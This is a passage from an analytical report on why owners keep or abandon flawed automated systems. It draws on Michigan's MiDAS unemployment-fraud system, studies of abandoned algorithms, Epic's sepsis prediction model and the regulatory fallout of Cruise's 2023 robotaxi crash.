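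Staff who pursued the debts knew even less. The head of the collections unit said she had never heard of the alleged error rate and had no power to stop collection. The bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were sound. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop Patti Jo Cahoo from clearing a $7,095 debt and a $28,380 penalty through bankruptcy. About a month later, the agency reviewed its fraud finding against her and overturned it. This accountability gap existed within a single agency, whose employees pursued debts without being able to see or correct the mistakes behind them.

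Outside pressure grew in 2015, when a group of claimants sued state officials in April. In August, Michigan Public (2015) reported that two professors had sent their concerns to the US Department of Labor. One of them, Gray, explained that MiDAS could send a person five or six notices about eligibility, followed by a separate accusation of fraud for each. That month, Moffett-Massey had the automatic decisions switched off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

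The timing fits the explanation that the person in charge had not known about the problem and acted once she did. But the agency was also facing a lawsuit by then, so she had more to lose by leaving the system alone. Escalation of commitment is a weaker explanation, because she took over after the agency had largely put MiDAS in place. She also did not accept that the practice had been wrong. When a federal official warned her in September that a computer was not allowed to make these decisions, she replied that the rules contained no such limit. In November, the Labor Department formally found that Michigan had broken federal law, partly because no employee had assessed whether people were credible or had meant to deceive.

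### Did staff involvement make the decisions safe?

The state later reviewed the old cases, including many in which staff had taken some part. The results are a rare test of whether a flawed system becomes safe when it only advises people.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first result, that 93 percent of the fraud findings examined were wrong. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave interim figures for cases with staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and final figures for cases with and without staff involvement in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*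 (2017).

| Result announced | Original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer and staff | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer and staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The better comparison is between 85 percent and 44 percent. People often use 93 percent instead of 85 percent, but that figure comes from a different stage of the review than the 44 percent. If the final total includes all the cases from 2016, reviewers reversed about 74 percent of the computer-only findings they added later.

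Findings that involved staff were therefore reversed roughly half as often, but staff involvement probably does not explain the whole gap. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a person's failure to reply, and the Labor Department had found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it examined were automatic decisions of this kind. The agency also did not assign cases to staff at random. It sent some to investigators for further action, and those cases may already have differed from the rest.

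However, this human review was weak. Staff who made decisions used the same if-then rules as the computer. An employee typed in answers that Hyon Pak, who also sued, had given on paper two years earlier, and MiDAS closed his case about four hours later. An employee still swore that she had decided it. The agency could not easily say which decisions were automatic. It once estimated that about 14.8 percent might have been, but its final review put 64 percent of the cases in the computer-only group.

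The reasons for the reversals show that staff lacked accurate information about claimants. In 72 percent of the staff-assisted cases that reviewers had reversed by May 2017, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, so an employee who opened the file would have seen the same false weekly earnings that MiDAS had used. In another 15 percent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. Checking a computer's conclusion against the data it used does little good, and a reviewer needs other evidence and the freedom to disagree.

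A reversal did not always mean that the person had done nothing wrong. The agency reported that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. It also reversed wage-averaging cases when the employer did not supply weekly figures, which happened often. Cole and another plaintiff had signed judgments admitting fraud. But the fourfold penalty depended on intent, so these were still serious errors, and few organizations would accept a 44 percent reversal rate for penalties of this size. Under the decision rule, staff involvement may have halved p, the chance of harm, but L was as large as before for anyone wrongly penalized.

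### Eleven more years

From August 2015 only trained staff could find someone guilty of fraud. Michigan later passed a law against basing such findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. But MiDAS still helped process and investigate claims, and its earlier decisions continued to affect people. In 2021 Bridge Michigan reported that the agency was taking nearly $300 every two weeks from the benefits of a woman named Christian to recover an old debt, even though it had cleared her of fraud. Her lawyer said that people called him every day with MiDAS problems like the earlier ones. His callers are not a representative sample, so their reports can't be used to estimate an error rate.

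About 3.5 million Michigan workers then turned to the agency during the pandemic. Between January 2020 and December 2022, the agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7 percent of them, partly through rules in MiDAS, according to a state audit covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential. It had made no payments on nearly 80 percent of the roughly 800,000 investigations still open. Much of the suspicion was justified, since the agency may have paid billions of dollars on fraudulent claims. Fines were no longer automatic, but honest claimants caught in the backlog could still wait a long time for money.

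Those who ran the system bore little of the harm. In early 2017 the state settled the first lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection and review the old findings. Cahoo and others brought a second lawsuit on behalf of about 67,000 people. The judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures did not meet basic standards of fairness, but refused to let the case proceed as a class action because different faults had affected different people. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like those the remaining plaintiffs received were unlawful (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). Claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

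The state owed more than $20.8 million in refunds after the review, and in October 2022 it spent $20 million to settle a separate class action, according to Bridge Michigan. Together, these sums are about half the price of a new system. The state's loss was smaller than this total, because the refunds returned money it should not have taken.

In April 2023 the agency signed a ten-year contract with the consulting firm Deloitte for a replacement, at an estimated cost of $78 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) said the new system would replace both MiDAS and MiWAM, the website where people managed their claims, and be fully working within two years. The agency's director, Julia Dale, had told WKAR (2022) that MiDAS was a closed system, which left the agency largely dependent on its vendor for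 access to its own data. By late 2025 the agency planned to move employers to the new system that December and claimants the next summer, but SBAM's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency Delays the Rollout of MiUI System* (2025) reported another delay.

The agency fully launched the new system, MiUI, only on November 9, 2026, after closing its services for a week to move the records. *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026) names MiWAM as the part that went permanently offline. The contract also covered MiDAS, and Briscoe reported in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026) that MiUI completely replaces the old system.

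The difficulty of replacing MiDAS explains its long survival better than attachment to a past decision does. The agency could end automatic fraud decisions by switching off one feature, but retiring MiDAS meant rebuilding the system that paid the state's unemployed workers. If attachment had been the main reason, new leaders should have dropped the system sooner. Dale, whom the governor appointed in 2021, was the agency's eleventh director in as many years, so MiDAS outlasted many people who had no part in choosing it. Keeping it until a substitute was ready was probably right, but the years the agency waited before looking for one are harder to defend.

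### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied what leads organizations to abandon harmful systems. They define abandonment as a decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of the harm it does or could do. Unlike repair, abandonment gives up that kind of automation altogether. Making a facial recognition system more accurate would satisfy someone who objects to its mistakes, but not someone who objects to the surveillance. Michigan's 2015 decision falls between repair and abandonment, because the agency stopped automatic judgments of fraud but kept the software that had made them.

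Johnson and colleagues gathered 40 cases in which critics had called for an organization to drop an algorithm. They built a timeline for each from public sources and found six recurring phases:

- *Discovery*: people learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
- *Diagnosis*: critics collect evidence, for instance by testing the algorithm's outputs or requesting public records.
- *Dissemination*: they spread their concerns through the press, social media or protests.
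- *Dialogue*: the owner responds, sometimes by denying the problem.
- *Decision*: the owner or an authority repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it as it is.
- *Death*: the owner stops using the system and deals with its effects, while people it harmed may seek redress.

Campaigns often skip phases or go back to earlier ones. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, had a chatbot called Tessa that gave harmful advice. When a user described this on Instagram, a senior employee accused her of lying, then withdrew the comment after an outcry. The charity later abandoned the chatbot.

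By the time of the study, 24 of the 40 algorithms had been abandoned and 16 were still in use. In most of the 24 cases, an organization that built or used the algorithm chose to end it, sometimes under pressure, without an order from a court or regulator. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child abuse reports two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, four years into the tool's trial. Forcing an owner to stop took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

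Owners gave up consumer products fastest. Chatbot users can see what the system does and complain in public, while people scored by a government agency may not know that an algorithm is involved. Chatbots are also easier to remove than systems that other work depends on. After courts ruled against algorithms that decided who could receive care, officials had to scramble to find another way to decide, such as training human assessors. MiDAS had both features that slow removal, since the people it judged often did not know they were under suspicion and the agency's other work depended on it.

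A flawed system abandoned in one place may remain in use elsewhere. PredPol, which sold software that predicts where crime will happen, kept contracts with dozens of American cities after others had dropped it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name to Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, later acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the software. Johnson and colleagues call this reincarnation, but they give examples and do not say how often abandoned systems return.

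Johnson and colleagues counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organization had dropped it, so their 24 abandoned algorithms include PredPol, which had other customers. Fewer than 24 must therefore have gone out of use everywhere.

Vendors have little reason to stop selling a flawed system if only their customers pay for the harm. When courts ruled against how Arkansas had introduced an algorithm for allocating home care, the state paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut. Hundreds of others who were similarly affected received no compensation. The vendor, interRAI, paid nothing toward the settlement, so its share of the harm in the decision rule was close to zero.

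### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study of governments only, identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news stories and official documents, mostly during 2020. They then recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision.

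| Factor | Systems | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Concerns about procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
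| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The shares add up to far more than 100 percent because each system had 2.4 recorded factors on average. The table cannot show which factor was decisive when, for example, a newspaper investigation leads to an official review, which then convinces the agency that the system does not work.

Even so, agencies' doubts about whether a system worked appear more than twice as often as their concerns about privacy, fairness or bias. One would expect this from agencies that bear only part of the harm their systems cause. Missed fraud is a problem for the agency itself, while false accusations mainly hurt the people accused. But officials may also have been more willing to admit publicly that software performed poorly than that it treated people unfairly.

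Governments cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a trial and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or suspensions imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition, though some of the police forces involved may already have tried it. Of the 31 systems cancelled after use, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Owners seldom seem to have dropped a running system without outside pressure.

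Redden and colleagues include MiDAS in their study and date it from 2013 to 2015. Those dates are accurate for the automated fraud assessments, which they list as having stopped. But the agency used the system itself for another eleven years, so a list of cancellations can include systems that were only restricted.

### How often owners keep flawed systems

Neither study can answer this question, because of how the researchers found their cases. Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns that covered different fields and had left enough public information to reconstruct events. Redden and colleagues looked only for paused or cancelled systems. A system whose owner found a serious flaw, told nobody and kept using it would not appear in either study. A system that an owner quietly dropped could also be missed.

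The published cases, in which 16 of 40 algorithms (40 percent) were still in use, therefore can't show what share of all flawed systems owners keep. Suppose there were 400 flawed systems and critics had campaigned against only those 40. If owners kept all the other 360, they would have kept 376 of the 400, or 94 percent. If they quietly dropped half of the 360, they would have kept 196, or 49 percent.

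Florida's complete job records let Grunwald and Rappaport avoid this problem in studying police officers, but Redden and colleagues had no government registers of automated systems to work from. For a proper estimate, researchers would need to list all the systems in some field or region, test them all for serious flaws in the same way, and follow each one for years. They would also need to record what each system was still doing, since an owner may remove one function and keep the rest.

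## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of American hospitals when researchers found that it worked poorly. Each hospital had to decide for itself whether to keep it, whereas a single agency had decided what to do about MiDAS. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis is easy to mistake for other illnesses. Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used by many hospitals, released the model in 2018 to give staff earlier warning.

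### How the model works and how it spread

The first version is a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, including whether anyone has ordered antibiotics, and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, the record system alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to test or treat the patient. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

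Epic developed its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Academic researchers had built many such models too, but few had reached hospital wards. Epic's was easy to switch on because 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems already used its records software, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported.

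The model was also free. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an "honor roll" program through which Epic gave health systems up to $1 million for using its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Epic replied that the program was voluntary and that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis model or its own.

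Outside checks on hospital prediction tools came late. The US Food and Drug Administration first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and a company other than Epic made it, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*. TechTarget reported that researchers who searched for independent tests of Epic's prediction tools, including those for conditions other than sepsis, found only 22 studies published between 2018 and August 2025.

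### The 2021 test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan's health system, which had a license for the sepsis model but no independent evidence that it worked. Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021.

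The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ failure, all within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7 percent.

The researchers first measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Pick one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis:

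AUC = P(score of patient with sepsis > score of patient without)

A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Epic's information sheet listed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse* (2021) described this as the model being correct 63 percent of the time. That is misleading, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, not what share of sepsis cases it catches.

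The share of sepsis cases the model catches depends on the alert threshold. At Michigan's threshold of 6, it flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight of them to find one case, as Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Reassessing patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have taken 109 evaluations per case.

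Doctors noticed many sepsis patients without the model's help. About 60 percent of those the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The patients who stood to gain most were the 183, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases, whom the model flagged and staff treated late.

### The dispute over thresholds and timing

Epic called the test's set-up "hypothetical" and said that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said, in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that each health system has to set its own thresholds and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might have missed.

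The objection about thresholds is weak. The threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. Staff would have checked about 38 flagged patients (6,971 divided by 183) for each one whose late treatment an alert might have sped up. A hospital could reasonably accept that if the checks were quick and staff kept taking the alerts seriously after dozens of false ones. Michigan's result may also be worse than most. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

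The disagreement about timing was more serious, though Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its calculations. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way can score well by identifying patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and so don't need a warning.

Kamran and colleagues tested for this using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

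| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before staff suspected sepsis. Part of the decline occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the AUC of Epic's model fell further, as one would expect if the model relied partly on doctors' suspicions.

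A model that predicts poorly can still help patients if its alerts make staff act sooner. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that alerts from the first version led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, without increasing harmful treatment, in a randomized trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. This trial is the best evidence for keeping the original model, but pharmacists received the alerts as well as doctors, so the benefit may have depended on how the hospital organized its response.

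Other results are less convincing. One study found that the odds of dying from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. However, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care has not improved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not get antibiotics to patients any sooner.

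### Who kept the original model?

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, before its researchers had published anything about the model, because nurses complained that there were too many. Across 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43 percent in the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, even though the number of patients fell by 35 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*.

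Michigan later ended the pause, and it was using the first version's alerts when it replaced them with the second version's in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their criticism. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments in Houston that used the first version throughout 2023. STAT reported that other hospitals turned the alerts off, or left them on while doctors learned to ignore them. It is unclear how many did either.

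Epic's figures show that the original model remained common in 2025. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 health care organizations were using the first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had the second version, but more than 100 organizations still had the first.

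### Did the repair work?

Epic started work on the second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). It released the new version in 2022. The new model replaces the single formula with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

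Wong and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they ran both versions on the same patients. Their study covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained the new version locally. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Comparing the new figures with the AUC of 0.63 from the 2021 study would exaggerate the improvement, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

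The new version was also much better at detecting sepsis before staff suspected it, which the old one had failed to do. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted, depending on the site.

Dutta and colleagues got similar results at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group that trained the new version on about 250,000 of its own encounters. They tested it on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition Epic had used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. Excluding scores calculated after doctors had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference. But excluding scores calculated after the first lactate test, a blood test doctors often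 order when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC to 0.75, so the model's accuracy may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

False alarms remain the main problem because sepsis is rare, so even a small error rate among patients without it produces more false alerts than correct ones. At Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the new study had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of them, the model flagged 25 of the 41, along with 163 of the other 959 (17 percent). That meant 13 percent of the 188 alerts were correct. Across the four systems, the share of correct alerts was between 13 and 26 percent, roughly twice that of the original model.

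Some patients also develop sepsis too soon for the model to help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing them for some hours after each one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that this made the alerts less reliable. They tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. But clinicians receive alerts one at a time, and the AUC for hourly predictions was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts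 for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can block a later warning about the same patient.

A lack of local training may explain part of the gap between Tufts and the other hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, individual predictions about the next eight hours had an AUC of 0.84, although Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC differently.

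The repair therefore improved the predictions substantially, at least in hospitals that trained the model on their own patients. None of these three studies measured its effect on deaths, so it is unknown whether the repaired model saves more lives. Epic also did not retire the faulty first version, and the repair did nothing for patients in the organizations that kept it. Local training requires data and specialist staff that smaller hospitals may not have.

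### Vendor, hospital and clinician

Epic builds the model, the hospital switches it on and sets the threshold, and a doctor or nurse is responsible for the patient, so each can easily blame another. Epic said in 2021 that choosing thresholds was the health systems' job. A hospital could reply that it had relied on Epic's information sheet, which listed an AUC of at least 0.76. The clinician who receives the alert has the least control over the model, since an individual nurse cannot retrain it or turn it off for the ward. Clinicians can at least examine the patient, whereas the staff who checked MiDAS's fraud findings often had only the same misleading wage data that the computer had used.

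Epic bore a small share of the harm (s in the decision rule). Patients suffer when the model misses a case, and nurses lose time to false alarms. The damage to Epic's reputation may have encouraged it to finish the new version, but the company had started work on it before the worst publicity.

Lack of information probably explains why hospitals adopted the model better than it explains why they kept it. Epic said customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but even a hospital that can read the formula has to test it on its own patients to learn how often it fails. Before 2021, few hospitals had evidence from anyone but Epic. After the Michigan study received national coverage, hospital managers almost certainly knew about the doubts, although they may have believed their own patients were different. The hospital at Michigan kept using the alerts after its own researchers had publicly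 criticized them.

Sunk cost may have played a part even though the model was free. Becker's Hospital Review reported that some hospitals saw benefits only after spending at least a year refining it. Staff who had done that work might have been reluctant to discard it, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the cost of a replacement, R in the decision rule, explains much of the same behavior. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, so a hospital that drops one warning system has to connect another to its records and teach staff a new routine. Older screening rules, based on a few vital signs and test results, also have problems, and Wong and colleagues judge the second version of the Epic model better than the common ones.

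The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied show how hard it can be to remove a model. The best test would have run both versions silently for a while, so that alerts could not affect what doctors did, but the researchers could not do this because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care." Singh had argued in 2021 for more open-source models that hospitals could test easily and turn off if they proved useless.

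### What made hospitals abandon stents

Hospitals also have to decide when to abandon physical devices, and the evidence on those decisions covers many more hospitals. *The When and Why of Abandonment* examines coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the heart's arteries, using records of about two million patients admitted to Florida hospitals from 1995 to 2007. During that time, hospitals had reason to abandon a technology either when a better one appeared or when new evidence cast doubt on whether the one in use worked.

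For-profit hospitals switched to a better technology faster than non-profit ones, but they were no faster to abandon their current one when the only new information was that it might not work. Academic medical centers, which combine treatment with teaching and research, had the highest rates of abandonment in both situations. Differences between hospitals also explained more of the variation in abandonment than differences between individual doctors did.

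A plausible reason is that a better device gives a hospital a new service to offer, while doubts about an old one only threaten income from a procedure it already performs. Academic hospitals share these financial concerns, but their staff also have scientific reputations to protect, which makes published evidence harder to ignore. If so, hospitals that depend most on income from a technology will respond slowly to evidence against it unless someone offers a replacement or makes the harm more expensive for them. The importance of the organization also suggests that individual doctors' attachment to flawed technology is not the main reason hospitals keep it.

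The sepsis model only partly fits this pattern. Michigan, an academic center, was among the first to expose the flaw and later adopted the new version, but it did not stop using the old alerts for good until it had a replacement. This may be because a doctor chooses a stent for each patient and can choose differently the next day, while a hospital sets up its alerts for whole wards at once. Epic knows which organizations still use the first version, and sorting them by type of hospital would show whether academic centers have also been quicker to abandon flawed software.

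## Cruise's robotaxis and General Motors' driver assistance

Hospitals kept a flawed sepsis model that had cost them nothing to buy. General Motors (GM), by contrast, stopped funding the self-driving taxis of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Fourteen months earlier, one of the taxis had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. If money already spent were the main reason organizations keep flawed systems, Cruise should have been one of the hardest to abandon. GM did keep part of what it had paid for by merging Cruise's technical staff into its work on driver assistance for private cars.

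### The collision on October 2, 2023

In 2023 Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed the cars to operate without drivers, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had allowed Cruise to charge fares. Contractors in Arizona could connect to a car that needed help, but they did not watch each car continuously. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events of October 2 from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultants Exponent.

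At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan met, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

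| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
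| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

The car dragged the woman because its software misread the impact as a side collision. Depending on the type of collision, the software either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, and in this case it pulled the car over. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but a wheel slipped against the woman's legs, triggering a fault mode that stopped it. The Nissan's driver had fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

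Cruise said its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked the moment she entered its lane, although no human driver could have reacted that fast. Koopman makes the stronger point that the danger was visible earlier, when she was stranded in traffic one lane away, and that some drivers would have slowed down then. Exponent also accepted that an alert driver would have investigated after the impact before driving on. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote staff or by keeping a safety driver in it.

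### What Cruise told regulators

The contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening. Even so, Cruise first rated the crash as minor, and the dragging did not come up in its emergency chat channel until 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders and some of the people giving the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company met officials later that day, according to the Quinn Emanuel findings published by Cruise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) gave a milder account, in which the staff who briefed regulators learned of the dragging "on the fly" while watching the video with them, which may be true of some of those staff but not all.

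Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let officials ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. City officials saw the full video. The DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023) describes footage that ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the rest of the event from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

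The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, got a copy of the full video on October 3. But Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed that day and on October 11. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead regulators in the meetings. The October 3 report led to a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

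Lost information therefore explains only the first few hours. By the morning of October 3, the people running Cruise knew what their car had done, but they kept the fleet on the road. The chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event." The regulators, who had the power to stop the cars, did not know what the car had done.

### How the permit suspension stopped the cars

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, effective immediately. The main grounds, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, and it could get the permits back only by showing that it had corrected the problems. Cruise kept its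 permit for testing with a safety driver.

Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and it then stopped its supervised driving too. On November 2 it recalled the collision software in 950 cars. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had already written an update that would have kept the car still on October 2. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications left, followed by nine others in December. Cruise also cut 24 percent of its workforce.

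The financial penalties came later and were small.

| Payment | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million | Her injuries |
| CPUC penalty, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA penalty, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal fine, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report |

SFist (2024) reported the settlement, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* sets out the federal civil penalty. The CPUC could fine Cruise no more than $7,500 a day (Claims Journal, 2024), and Cruise had at first offered $75,000 in total. The four payments total about $10.1 million. GM later expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise, so the payments equaled less than four days of those expected savings.

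In the decision rule, fines and settlements raise s, the owner's share of the harm, while a suspended permit lowers V, the value of the system in its role after running costs. Cruise could earn nothing from driverless rides in California but still had to pay its engineers, so V was below zero for as long as the suspension lasted, whatever a court might later decide about damages. The DMV could impose this loss immediately because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Michigan's fraud system and the first Epic sepsis model needed no such permit, and both stayed in use for years after their flaws became public.

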